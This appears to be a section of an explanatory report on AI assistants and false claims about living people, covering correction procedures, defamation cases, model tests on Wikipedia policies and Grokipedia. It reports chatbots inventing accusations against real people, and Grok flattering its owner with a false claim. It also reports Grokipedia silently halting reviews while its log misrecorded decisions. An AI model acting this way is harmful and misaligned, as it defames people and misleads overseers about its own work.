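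The company would first need to record each complaint, with the exact text of the answer, the user's question, the date, the model version and any pages the system retrieved. Wikipedia's software keeps most of this automatically. If Roe has only a screenshot from her neighbor, the company should accept it and try to reproduce the answer itself. The record should be confidential, since a public list of complaints would repeat the accusations, but Roe should be able to see her own entry and the reasons for the decision.

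The company would then look for a reliable source that makes the claim about the right person. If it found none, it would block the claim, even if Roe could not prove her innocence. If several newspapers had reported the bribe, the assistant could keep describing the allegation along with her denial, and she would have to take up any error with the newspapers. Under this test, Epstein could not have removed his criminal record. A true accusation that no newspaper has covered would disappear if its subject complained, a drawback Wikipedia's editors already accept.

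For a low-profile person, the company should withhold a damaging claim while it looks for sources. That follows Wikipedia's practice of removing a claim first and discussing it afterwards, and noyb asked for something similar in Holmen's case.

One clean answer after a repair proves very little. If the false claim appears in a fraction r of answers, the chance that n independent tests all miss it is

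(1 − r)^n.

To bring that chance down to 5%, the company needs roughly 3/r tests, or about 300 for a claim that appears in one answer out of 100. If it tries 20 different wordings, it needs about 6,000 tests, and it has to repeat them with and without search and after every model update. A program can do this easily. The company should also check that the corrected assistant can still describe Keene's real conviction and his work for the FBI, and write about other people with his name.

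Someone outside the product team should make the decision. Product managers want the assistant to answer as many questions as possible, while lawyers may prefer to block anything that could lead to a suit. A separate reviewer could still favor the company that pays them, so a person whose request is refused should be able to ask for a second opinion from someone outside the company. At present, the next step is to complain to a regulator, which can take a long time, as it did in Holmen's case.

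Finally, the company would need to publish figures that outsiders could use to judge the system. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. The company completed 75,560 at least in part, denied 1,066 (1.4%), and responded in less than 72 hours on average. It also received 751,976 deletion requests and denied 1.7%. These rates look far better than the Wikimedia Foundation's but are no more informative about false claims, because the totals cover all kinds of requests from users about their data, which could include changing an email address or deleting an account. OpenAI doesn't separate out complaints about what ChatGPT tells other people.

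The figures would be more useful if they covered only complaints about claims in answers, separated public figures from low-profile people, and included how many blocked claims came back. Without that last number, a company could count a complaint like Keene's as resolved on the day it apologized.

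## Who is legally responsible for a false statement

Suppose voters read a false claim that Maria Roe, a council member, took a bribe. She loses her seat and wants to sue. If the claim was in her Wikipedia article, American law lets her sue the volunteer who wrote it, but usually not the Wikimedia Foundation. If an AI assistant made the claim up, there is no volunteer to sue, so the obvious defendant is the company that runs the assistant.

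### Why the Foundation can leave the rules to volunteers

Section 230, an American law from 1996, bars courts from treating a website as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user defames someone on Facebook, the user is responsible and Meta is not, according to Reason.

Jacob Rogers, one of the Foundation's lawyers, told Mullin that the Foundation could not run Wikipedia without any legal protection, because the damages could bankrupt it. Section 230 also lets the Foundation leave decisions about sources and living people to the volunteers. Rogers fears that if people could be held liable more easily, they would become so careful that they left out important public information.

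The living-persons policy therefore probably owes more to reputation and conscience than to fear of lawsuits against the Foundation. The Seigenthaler hoax embarrassed Wikipedia, and the trustees appealed to human dignity in their 2009 resolution. The law still mattered, since subjects can sue volunteers personally and Section 230 doesn't bind foreign courts, such as the Portuguese court that ruled for Caesar DePaço. But in the United States, volunteers could adopt a rule that editors must immediately remove badly sourced accusations, and the rule wouldn't make the Foundation liable whenever one stayed up. An AI company has to consider how a court would treat a similar promise.

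### Whether Section 230 covers a model's own text

Section 230 protects a website from liability only for information from "another information content provider", so the dispute is about who provides the words in an assistant's answer. A company could argue that its model only remixes what other people wrote. According to Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, that argument should fail if the false claim didn't exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it. The article also cites Eugene Volokh, the law professor who proposed notice-and-block, for the point that people also speak by rearranging words they have encountered, and that doesn't excuse them from libel. Reason reports that Chris Cox, a former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, also thinks it doesn't protect AI companies in this situation.

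The remix argument is stronger when an assistant uses retrieval. An assistant that quotes a false sentence from a newspaper adds little more than a search engine does. A paraphrase is harder to classify, especially if it makes the newspaper's claim slightly worse.

The closest rulings concern advertising. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (Goldman, 2026) describes two decisions about Meta from March 2026. In *Bouck*, the court rejected Meta's Section 230 defense because the company's generative AI had allegedly contributed to the text of the ads. In *Suddeth*, the court accepted the defense because the plaintiffs had focused on how Meta's algorithms amplified ads. According to Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, no court in the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, had let a claim proceed before *Bouck* on the theory that a platform created an unlawful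 ad because someone had made it with the platform's AI tool. The *Bouck* plaintiffs still lost in June, when the court held that federal securities law preempted their claims.

AI companies have sometimes chosen not to rely on Section 230. Google left it out of its motion to dismiss Robby Starbuck's defamation suit, and Fortune (2025) reported that the chatbot company Character.AI had not raised it in a lawsuit over harm to users. The companies may doubt that the defense would work, or prefer not to risk a ruling against them. In 2023 Senator Josh Hawley proposed amending Section 230 to exclude generative AI, perhaps because he thought the law might otherwise cover it, or to remove any doubt. No court seems to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's defamatory answer.

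### What a person has to prove

Even if Section 230 doesn't apply, Roe still has to prove defamation. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, a law firm's guide, lists four elements under American law:

- **A false statement of fact about her.** A low opinion of her work on the council doesn't count.
- **Communication to a third party,** which lawyers call publication. An answer to a single neighbor may be enough.
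- **Fault** on the part of whoever published the statement.
- **Harm** to her reputation, such as a lost job or contract.

A model can make a false statement by combining true facts about different people. Microsoft's Bing did this to Jeffery Battle, a professor, when it joined his biography to a convicted terrorist's with the word "However". Battle sued, but in October 2024 the court sent the case to arbitration, so it may never produce a public ruling.

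The fault a plaintiff must prove depends on who they are. A private person generally has to show negligence, meaning the defendant did not take reasonable care. A public figure has to show actual malice, meaning the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. Despite the name, actual malice has nothing to do with spite. The evidence must be clear and convincing, and the Delaware Superior Court explains that it must concern the individuals responsible for the publication, not just the organization. As an elected official, Roe would probably face this higher standard, while a shopkeeper would not.

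This test suits a newspaper, where a reporter and an editor have read the sentence before it appears. At an AI company, there may be no employee who saw the sentence before someone complained about it, so a court would have no earlier knowledge to examine.

A complaint can matter more for an assistant than for a newspaper. Courts usually judge fault at the time of publication, so a letter that arrives after an article is printed is weak evidence of what the editor knew beforehand. But an assistant writes a new answer each time, so if Roe complains on Monday and the assistant accuses her again on Tuesday, her complaint came before the second accusation.

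### Walters v. OpenAI

The most developed American decision so far is about Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT falsely linked to embezzlement. Frederick Riehl, the journalist who received the accusation, had asked about a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, and was on the foundation's board. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (Goldman, 2025) describes Walters as one of the foundation's media spokespeople, although earlier accounts said he had never worked for it.

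On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason of a Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three independent grounds.

The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact. ChatGPT had warned him that it couldn't open the document and that the lawsuit was more recent than its training data. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT made things up, had a copy of the real complaint, and found out within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

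The second ground was that Walters hadn't shown OpenAI was at fault. His lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people, according to the ABA Journal. Cason answered that a publisher isn't negligent merely because it knows it can make mistakes. Otherwise, any company that ran a language model would be liable for every error, however careful it was. Walters offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company led the industry in reducing errors. Cason also treated Walters as a public figure and found no actual malice.

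The third was harm. Walters admitted he had suffered none, and he couldn't claim punitive damages because he hadn't made the required request for a retraction.

These facts were unusually favorable to OpenAI. A voter who asked an assistant about Roe would probably have no court file to compare with the answer and might never learn that it was false. Courts in other states also don't have to follow a Georgia trial court's ruling.

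### Wolf River and the two Starbuck suits

Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm. Its salespeople noticed canceled contracts in late 2024, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. Former customers said they had read on Google that the state's attorney general had taken action against the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. Wolf River sued Google in March 2025 and alleges that none of the pages Google's AI Overview cited supported the claim. One customer allegedly canceled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claim was false.

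In *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), Volokh considers Wolf River's suit against Google considerably stronger than some earlier ones because the company apparently isn't a public figure and can point to lost business. Wolf River puts its losses at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to Minnesota's state courts because Google had missed the 30-day deadline to move it to federal court. No court seems to have ruled on the defamation claim itself since then. Defamation law covers companies like Wolf River, which Wikipedia's living-persons policy normally wouldn't.

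Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025. He alleged that its chatbot had falsely said he took part in the January 6 attack on the US Capitol and denied the Holocaust, and that Meta failed to correct these claims after repeated notices. They settled that August, so the case produced no ruling on whether Meta was liable. The terms are confidential, but Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

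Starbuck then sued Google in Delaware over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including false claims that he had raped a minor and shot a man in the leg. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) presents the case as one about Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, but Google had merged Bard into Gemini before August 2025.

On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss any part of the suit. Google had made three arguments.

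Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified anyone who received the statements. He relied partly on Google's own AI, which had allegedly told him that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe a system he accused of constant fabrication, but Adams wouldn't rule out that the number was right. A language model ordinarily can't look up how many people have received a particular claim, so the number may well be fabricated too. Starbuck also said that two people had approached him about what Google's AI had told them, but he will probably have to identify them later.

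Google also denied actual malice. Starbuck had complained publicly in December 2023 and February 2024, and a Google employee who tried to help him wrote that she had failed and resigned. Google's legal department then received letters on July 31 and August 12, 2025, and all 22 statements came after the second letter. The court hasn't seen the letters, but Adams thought they might have identified the same falsehoods and that the people responsible might have done nothing. She distinguished *Walters* on this point because Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would be false.

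Finally, Google argued that Starbuck hadn't shown damages as Tennessee law requires. Adams accepted his account of emotional distress, including his fear of an attack, as enough for now.

Her ruling means only that the case can continue. At this stage, a plaintiff in Delaware has to show that success is possible, not that it is probable. There appears to have been no later ruling in Starbuck's case. Federal courts require somewhat more, yet part of James Keene's suit against Google survived in federal court in September 2026, as Bot Mutiny reported.

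### German injunctions and English law

German courts have been quicker to hold companies responsible, at least provisionally. In September 2025 Campact, a campaign group, obtained an interim order against xAI from a Hamburg court. xAI's chatbot Grok had falsely claimed in a post on X that taxpayers funded the group. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and told the company to stop repeating it.

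A Munich court reached a similar result on May 28, 2026, in a case that two publishers in a Munich media group brought over Google's AI Overviews. According to an account from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), an overview falsely linked the publishers to scams when someone searched for them and accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam". PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* calls the decision the first German ruling to hold Google directly responsible for such a summary.

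The judges found that the overviews combined and rewrote material from other sites into new statements, so Google could not defend itself as merely a guide to other people's pages. They noted that the cited sources didn't support the claims. *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results* reports that Google faces a fine of up to about $285,000 if it breaks the order. According to Security Management, the court also denied the statements free-speech protection because an algorithm had produced them. Google told reporters that the decision was not yet final.

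A German court can forbid a false statement without proof of negligence or malice, which is the hardest part of an American claim. Such an order would suit Roe if she mainly wanted the accusation to stop, but it wouldn't compensate her, and it could cover only the claims she knows about.

In England, the main obstacle to a claim might be the size of the audience. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a claimant has to show serious harm to their reputation. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, expects that to be difficult if only one person saw the answer and didn't believe it. Because answers vary between users, a claimant may be unable to show how many people received the same accusation. English courts have also yet to decide who, if anyone, counts as the publisher of a model's statement.

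### What a disclaimer changes

A false statement is still false with a disclaimer, but the disclaimer can affect whether a reasonable reader would take the statement as fact, and it can be evidence that the company took care. Both effects helped OpenAI in *Walters*, but the warnings there were unusually specific. ChatGPT's replies to Riehl had included a warning that it couldn't read the document he was asking about. A general notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't help a voter judge whether the accusation against Roe is false.

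Adams refused to consider Google's disclaimers in Starbuck's case because she didn't know how they were worded, how prominent they were or who had seen them. The Munich court rejected Google's argument that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the answer. Goldman points out that if general disclaimers were enough to defeat lawsuits over fabricated statements, there would be little point in filing them. Courts may be reluctant to give disclaimers that much weight while companies advertise their assistants as accurate research tools. Tedone adds that disclaimers may become less effective as people come to trust AI more.

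Warnings may matter more for a user who repeats the claim. Anyone who republishes a fabricated accusation can face a defamation suit, and Quinn Emanuel notes that the saved conversation can show what the user knew. A tenant who read a warning and then posted the assistant's accusation against a landlord in a review would have trouble claiming they had not been told to check it.

### Whether a written rule helps or hurts the company

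A company that adopted its own living-persons rule could cite it in court as evidence that it takes care. This should matter most in suits by private people, which depend on whether the company was negligent. In *Walters*, OpenAI won partly because of unrebutted evidence about its efforts to reduce errors. AEI, an American think tank, published an argument that the ruling gives every AI company a reason to make similar efforts. In Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), the lawyers T. Markus Funk and Hope Anderson recommend four practices that a living-persons rule could require: testing what a model writes about individuals before release, responding quickly to complaints, logging answers, and having people review sensitive topics such as crime.

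However, a written rule could give plaintiffs evidence they now lack. Walters lost on negligence partly because he couldn't show what a reasonable publisher would have done. Suppose a company announces that its assistant will never accuse a private person of a crime without two reliable sources. If the assistant then calls a shopkeeper a thief and cites nothing, the shopkeeper's lawyer can quote the rule as the company's own view of reasonable care. The lawyer can also ask for the logs to find out whether the assistant checked for sources. If the company had received an earlier complaint, its records might show which employees read it and when. A public promise of accuracy could also weaken the disclaimer by giving users a reason to believe the answer.

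A public figure would gain less from a broken rule, because it doesn't prove that anyone knew the statement was false.

A rule that works also reduces the number of people with a reason to sue. Suppose it prevents two thirds of false accusations, about the same share of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers that the consistency check prevented. Better evidence for plaintiffs could make each remaining accusation more expensive for the company, but its expected losses would still fall unless the average cost more than tripled.

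No court seems to have ruled on the effect of such a rule, but the cases suggest indirectly that a company can't protect itself by having none. Starbuck could write to Google's legal department whether or not Google had a policy on false claims, and his letters are now central to his case. In *When ChatGPT Lies*, Pope and Levine-Patton (2026) advise plaintiffs' lawyers to look for repeated falsehoods and for companies that failed to correct them after a notice. Quinn Emanuel warns AI companies that "Ignoring notice is a bad fact" and advises them to set up a procedure for complaints.

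On this evidence, a rule that the company follows probably lowers its legal risk, while publishing a promise it doesn't keep may be worse than publishing none. The wording also matters, because a company will certainly break a promise never to make a false accusation. It can keep a promise to search for a reliable source before linking a private person to a crime, even if the search sometimes goes wrong.

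One company's rule could also affect its competitors. Goldman criticizes using industry practice as a test of negligence, because OpenAI is so large that it more or less sets the standard it has to meet, and smaller companies may struggle to match it. If OpenAI or Google adopted a strict living-persons rule, plaintiffs could cite it against companies that had none. But as long as no large company has one, each can say that its own practice is normal for the industry.

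## Whether a model can apply these rules itself

A company that adopts a living-persons rule can't have volunteers apply it to every answer, so the model would mostly have to apply the rule itself. The simplest approach is to put the rule in the model's instructions. Researchers have tried this with Wikipedia's neutrality policy, and the early results were poor.

### Tests on Wikipedia's neutrality policy

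Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Like an AI*, asked three models to judge whether the wording of Wikipedia edits was neutral. Each pair of edits, made between 2004 and 2019, contained text that a Wikipedia editor had objected to as biased and the editor's rewrite of it. A model saw one version and labeled it "biased" or "neutral".

The researchers gave the models one of three definitions of neutrality: a minimal one, Wikipedia's own guidelines, or those guidelines plus a description of the kinds of bias in the sample. They also gave either no examples or ten examples of editors' past decisions. Each model judged 300 edits with each of the six resulting prompts.

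Half the edits were biased, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The models averaged 58% accuracy, and the best prompt reached about 64%. None of the three models did significantly better with Wikipedia's guidelines than with the minimal definition. A company that pasted the living-persons policy into a prompt might also see little improvement.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. Without examples, ChatGPT 3.5 labeled 83% of the edits biased, while Mistral-Medium tended to call biased edits neutral. GPT-4 made both kinds of mistakes about equally often. If models differed in the same way on claims about people, one would delete harmless facts and another would let accusations through under the same rule.

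The low scores may partly reflect the researchers' use of a single editor's rewrite to decide which version was neutral, since other editors might have disagreed. In an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite, people found the biased word in a sentence only 37% of the time. Some of the living-persons rules are easier to apply, because it is usually clearer whether a newspaper article reports a conviction than whether an adjective is loaded.

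In a second experiment, GPT-4 rewrote biased passages. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but it also made many changes they hadn't, and it added more than it cut. Paid participants compared its rewrites with the editors' without knowing who had written them, and chose GPT-4's as more neutral 70% of the time. Sometimes they had good reason, as with a passage that said a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor changed this to "treats", which sounds even more certain, while one of GPT-4's versions had "claims to treat". But in a biography of a living person, every added phrase could be an unsourced claim, and readers who like the result may not notice.

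These models are now old. The study was part of a conference in May 2026, but ChatGPT 3.5 came out in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, as The Signpost (2026) pointed out in its July review. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with models from 2025 or 2026. Current models are far more capable in general, so they would probably score higher, but how much higher is unknown.

Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026) offer some indirect evidence about newer models. In *Epistemic Substitution*, a study of encyclopedia citations, they had Gemini Flash 3.6 and Claude Opus 5 follow a written manual to sort citations into eight types, such as news, opinion and government documents. One rule was to classify the cited work rather than the website, so an opinion column in a newspaper counts as opinion. The two models agreed on 81.8% of a sample of 400 citations.

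Two people then classified 200 of the same citations. Of these, the models had agreed on 150 and disagreed on 50.

| | Models agreed | Models disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Citations that both people classified | 150 | 50 |
| The two people agreed with each other | 135 | 15 |
| Gemini matched the people's shared answer | 134 | 3 |

When the models agreed with each other, their answer nearly always matched the standard set by the people, who usually disagreed among themselves on the cases where the models did. A company could use this by having two models apply a rule separately and treating any disagreement as a sign that the answer is uncertain. The task covered only the type of source, not its quality, but the living-persons policy requires similar decisions, such as whether a page is a court record or a news report about one.

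### ChatGPT's review of a draft

In August 2025 Jimmy Wales proposed using ChatGPT to give feedback on drafts submitted to Wikipedia. He had tried it on one draft. According to Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Reject Founder's AI Review Proposal* (2025), a summary of a report by 404 Media, ChatGPT misidentified Wikipedia's policies, suggested sources that didn't exist and recommended citing press releases, which the policies prohibit. Editors rejected the proposal, arguing that a system that gives incorrect advice would undermine Wikipedia's reliance on human judgment.

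A single draft can't show how often ChatGPT makes such mistakes, and the summary doesn't identify the version. Some of the mistakes also look avoidable. A system could give the model the relevant policies so that it didn't have to rely on memory, and a program could check whether each suggested source existed. But the neutrality test suggests that the model might still misapply a policy it was given.

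Editors who use language models described similar problems in interviews for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025). They said the output often violates the rules on neutrality, verifiability and original research. They check it against sources and rewrite it heavily before using it. The Signpost reported that English Wikipedia has since banned adding model-written text that nobody has reviewed.

### Models that look for errors

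Models have been more useful to Wikipedia when they point out possible errors and leave the decision to an editor. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) describes CLAIRE, a system built at Stanford that looks for contradictions in Wikipedia. A language model searches other articles for evidence about a statement, checks whether any of it conflicts, and searches again if necessary. It also looks up the differences between people or things with similar names. The system scores how likely the statement is to be inconsistent, from 0 to 1, and shows an editor the evidence.

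Eight experienced Wikipedia editors each spent 30 minutes looking for contradictions in one article with CLAIRE, and 30 minutes on another article with any other tools they liked, including search engines and chatbots. They found 64.7% more contradictions with CLAIRE. The group was small, and the researchers chose articles they knew contained several contradictions, so the benefit may be smaller in ordinary editing.

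Without an editor, the results were much less reliable. The researchers ran CLAIRE on 700 randomly chosen facts from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44, and people confirmed that 23 of those contradicted something else in the encyclopedia. An editor can dismiss the other 21 after reading the evidence, but a program that deleted everything it flagged would have removed them too. In a separate test on 478 facts, the best fully automatic system had an AUROC of 75.1%, meaning it would score a random inconsistent fact higher than a random consistent one about three times out of four. In *At least 80 million inconsistent facts on Wikipedia*, Bayer quotes the lead author, who concluded that language models are "effective copilots" but not ready to automate the task fully.

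The study dates from 2025 and used GPT-4o for tasks such as splitting articles into separate facts, so newer models might do better. Even a perfect version would catch only some errors about people. It could detect that one article reports an acquittal and another reports a conviction in the same trial, but it could miss a false accusation that appears only once, because that accusation may not contradict anything.

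### How Grokipedia is written and corrected

Grokipedia is the closest existing example of a model that makes these editorial decisions itself. xAI's model, Grok, writes and updates the articles and chooses their sources. The site launched with about 885,000 articles, many adapted from Wikipedia, and had more than six million by August 2026.

xAI doesn't appear to have published a living-persons policy for Grokipedia. Mehdizadeh and colleagues note that the company hasn't documented Grok's instructions or its method of choosing sources in much detail, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether Grok treats a shopkeeper differently from a senator.

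Grokipedia's readers can't edit articles directly. They highlight a passage and suggest a change, Grok approves or rejects it, and a public log shows the decision. In the site's first few months, the median suggestion got a decision in about three minutes, far faster than on most of Wikipedia's talk pages. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found that the system had approved or implemented 76.5% of factual corrections. But the logs also contained vandalism and attempts to slant articles, and a person whose correction Grok rejects has no volunteers to appeal to.

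DiResta and Robertson found no decisions after late April 2026 on the 34,519 pages they examined, and 13,002 suggestions were waiting by August. A sample of about 480 archived pages showed no changes to the articles either. Grokipedia posted no explanation. Someone who found a false accusation in their biography in May could have submitted a correction and waited all summer for a decision. The log was also unreliable. After an apparent mass rewrite in March, it listed as rejected many suggestions that Grok had accepted, although in several cases the corrections were in the articles.

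Updates resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026), a Turkish report from September 30, describes Grok as checking some articles again and processing readers' suggestions.

Errors on Grokipedia can also spread to assistants. By March 2026, AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. They had cited Wikipedia about 25 million times.

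### What Grokipedia gets wrong about people

Bill Adair, the journalist who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found two Grokipedia articles about himself. In one, Grok had merged him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002, so the article began with 19 years in minor league baseball and a stint managing the Chicago White Sox before describing his real career in journalism. The other article was about the right man, but Adair counted 32 errors in its 5,600 words (*Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, 2026). Both articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

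Adair classed only seven of the 32 errors as fabrications, so a check for invented claims alone would have missed most of them. Wikipedia's 700-word article about him had no errors, though he thought it emphasized trivial events and should have included some criticism of his work. He credited Grokipedia with finding details and context that Wikipedia lacked. Grokipedia's longer article was still riskier, because each extra detail could be wrong.

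Renée DiResta's entry had a different kind of error. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that it originally said her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. That was false, but Grok hadn't invented it, since other people had already made the accusation publicly. A rule about which sources to accept could have kept it out.

Grok has also proposed a false statement in a subject's favor. On January 31, 2026, it suggested adding to Elon Musk's entry that he had never been mentioned in the Epstein files, Columbia Journalism Review reported. A batch released the day before mentioned him several times. Wikipedia's sourcing rules also apply to flattering claims.

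Neutral wording is another problem. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Koch and Posztos (2026) compared Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians in November 2026. A program estimated whether the writer of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. They compared the results with the politicians' voting records in Congress, available for 1,022 of them. On both sites, the writer seemed more conservative when the politician was more conservative, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia, and the ratio was almost the same for current members of Congress.

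For example, both encyclopedias report that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed an abortion law in 2019, but Grokipedia introduces him in that sentence as "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician as that politician's supporters would. They found no sign that it gave extra help to candidates Musk's political committee had backed. Their program can't distinguish taking a side from describing someone's position, so some of the difference may come from Grokipedia discussing politicians' views more.

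### Where Grokipedia's sources differ

*What did Elon change?* found that Grokipedia's launch version already cited many more sources that Wikipedia's editors reject. An analysis by Alexios Mantzarlis, quoted by DiResta, found that nearly 22% of the Grokipedia articles relied on blacklisted sources, compared with 2.0% on Wikipedia.

Mehdizadeh and colleagues released their study in December 2025 and revised it in October 2026. The new version covers nearly 600,000 citations from 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently revised articles and their Grokipedia counterparts. News made up 43.5% of Wikipedia's citations and 30.9% of Grokipedia's. Wikipedia's share of academic sources was about 2.7 times Grokipedia's. Grokipedia's share of user-generated material, such as tweets, forum comments and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. Grokipedia also cited proportionally more government documents,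 a category that includes court records.

Wikipedia's rules for living people exclude most self-published posts and court records, so the pattern is what one might expect from an encyclopedia without those rules. But the study can't confirm that the policy causes the difference, because it is observational and doesn't separate articles about living people from the rest. Grokipedia also cited a smaller share of academic sources on geography and science, where the policy seldom applies, so at least part of the difference must have another cause. Wikipedia's general sourcing rules, the way Grok searches the web and xAI's instructions could all contribute. The categories describe a source's type, not its reliability, so a larger share of government documents isn't a fault in itself.

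Grokipedia has a steady rate of about 21 citations per 1,000 words across its articles, while Wikipedia's rate varies much more. Mehdizadeh and colleagues think this is consistent with a mechanical quota, though they can't confirm it. Wikipedia's policy asks for citations where someone might dispute a claim. A steady rate could leave an accusation without a source while a harmless sentence nearby gets one.

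By September 2026, Grokipedia had also begun to cite itself. The researchers found 269 such citations in 29 of the 1,000 articles. This is another form of circular sourcing, which a program could block with one line of code that rejects the site's own address.

### Has Maria Roe been charged with fraud?

An assistant could apply the rules more carefully than Grokipedia does if its designers made each rule a separate step. The following invented example shows how that might work.

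Suppose a user asks an assistant whether Maria Roe, a town councillor in Northmere, has been charged with fraud. The assistant needs retrieval to answer, because a model's memory is a poor basis for this kind of claim. Saeed and Razniewski (2026) found this in *LLMPEDIA*, a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that three model families, including GPT-5-mini, wrote from memory. In a random sample of the articles' claims, 68.4% were true, and the researchers couldn't confirm or refute another 30.5%. Under Wikipedia's burden of proof, an editor would have to leave out any contentious claims in that second group.

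The search returns three pages:

- A tabloid story from May 20 says that Roe, a Northmere council member, "has been charged" with fraud. It names no source.
- A county court docket has an entry from May 6 for a fraud case against a Maria Roe. It gives no age, address or occupation.
- A report from May 18 in the *Northmere Courier*, the local newspaper, says that the county prosecutor is investigating council member Roe's expense claims. She denies wrongdoing. The report doesn't mention a charge.

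A careless model could combine these pages into a confident "yes", with a link to the court's website.

**Identity.** The assistant first has to decide which pages are about the right Maria Roe. The tabloid and the *Courier* both mention her council seat. The docket gives only a name, so the assistant can't use it as evidence about her. Grok failed at this step with Bill Adair.

A small-town council member is a borderline public figure. If she counts as one, an allegation against her needs several reliable third-party sources. If she doesn't, and no court has convicted her, the assistant should seriously consider leaving the allegation out. When only one acceptable newspaper has reported it, both standards favor leaving it out, so the assistant doesn't have to decide whether she is a public figure.

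The tabloid fails the sourcing rule, and its story may be just an exaggerated version of the *Courier*'s report from two days earlier. The docket would fail even if it gave Roe's address, because it is a court record. The *Courier* passes because it is an edited newspaper that did its own reporting. But it supports only the claim it makes, that prosecutors are investigating Roe, and not a claim that they have charged her.

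**The rule on accusations.** An investigation, a charge and a conviction are different things. The user asked about a charge, and no acceptable source reports one. The investigation is also a kind of accusation, and the assistant has only one acceptable source for it.

**Abstention.** The model might still be confident that the docket entry is about this Roe, and some rough arithmetic would seem to support it. Suppose four other people in the county share her name, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of facing a fraud case this year. Suppose also that the investigation gives the council member a 30% chance. Since the docket shows one such case, the chance that it is hers is roughly

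0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 4 × 0.001) = 0.3 / 0.3028, or about 99%.

But the 30% is a guess. If the real figure is 5%, the result falls to about 93%. The *Courier* published its report 12 days after the docket entry and didn't mention a charge, which should lower the estimate further. An assistant that required 99% confidence before making a damaging claim would accuse her if it guessed 30% but not if it guessed 5%. Wikipedia's rule avoids this problem because it requires a reliable source that connects the case to her, and there isn't one.

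The assistant would therefore answer:

> I found no reliable report that prosecutors have charged Maria Roe, the Northmere council member, with fraud. News coverage may be incomplete, so the county prosecutor's office is the best place to check.

This answer doesn't mention the tabloid or the docket, since that would pass on the accusation. It also leaves out the investigation, and that omission is harder to defend, because the *Courier*'s report is probably true and a voter in Northmere has good reason to want to know about it. Many towns have only one newspaper, so a rule that requires several sources can hide nearly everything about a local official. A company could reasonably make an exception for elected officials' conduct in office, and let the assistant attribute the investigation to the *Courier* and include Roe's denial. That would be looser than Wikipedia's rule, and the company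 should adopt it deliberately for all such officials rather than leave the model to improvise it in a single case.

### The same question after a conviction

Now suppose a regional daily, a national newspaper and the *Courier* each sent a reporter to court, and all three report that a jury convicted Roe on October 14. The user asks the same question.

The newspapers identify her as the Northmere council member, so the assistant no longer has to guess who she is. Three edited publications did their own reporting, which satisfies the requirement for several sources. The rule on accusations protects people whom no court has convicted, so it no longer applies. Her public status makes less difference too, because the conviction concerns her conduct in office. The assistant would answer:

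> Yes. On October 14, a jury convicted Maria Roe, a Northmere council member, of fraud over her expense claims, according to the *Northmere Courier* and two other newspapers. She has said she will appeal.

The assistant should link to all three reports but doesn't need to cite the docket. It should write that a jury convicted her of fraud and not call her a fraudster, since the label adds judgment but no information. The tabloid is still not an acceptable source, even though its prediction was right.

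This answer would become wrong if a higher court overturned the conviction, but the October reports would still be online and may well outnumber reports of the appeal. Before repeating a conviction, the system should run a second search for an appeal, a pardon or a new trial.

### Which steps need a person

Programs, models and people could divide the work on Roe's case as follows.

| Step | A program can | A model has to judge | A person has to |
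|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Compare names, towns, offices and dates | Whether two reports describe the same woman | Ask the court whose case is on the docket |
| Public status | Look for her on a list of elected officials | How much coverage she gets apart from this story | Decide whether town council members count as public figures |
| Sourcing | Look up ratings and recognize court websites | Whether a page makes the exact claim and did its own reporting | Rate newspapers that aren't on any list |
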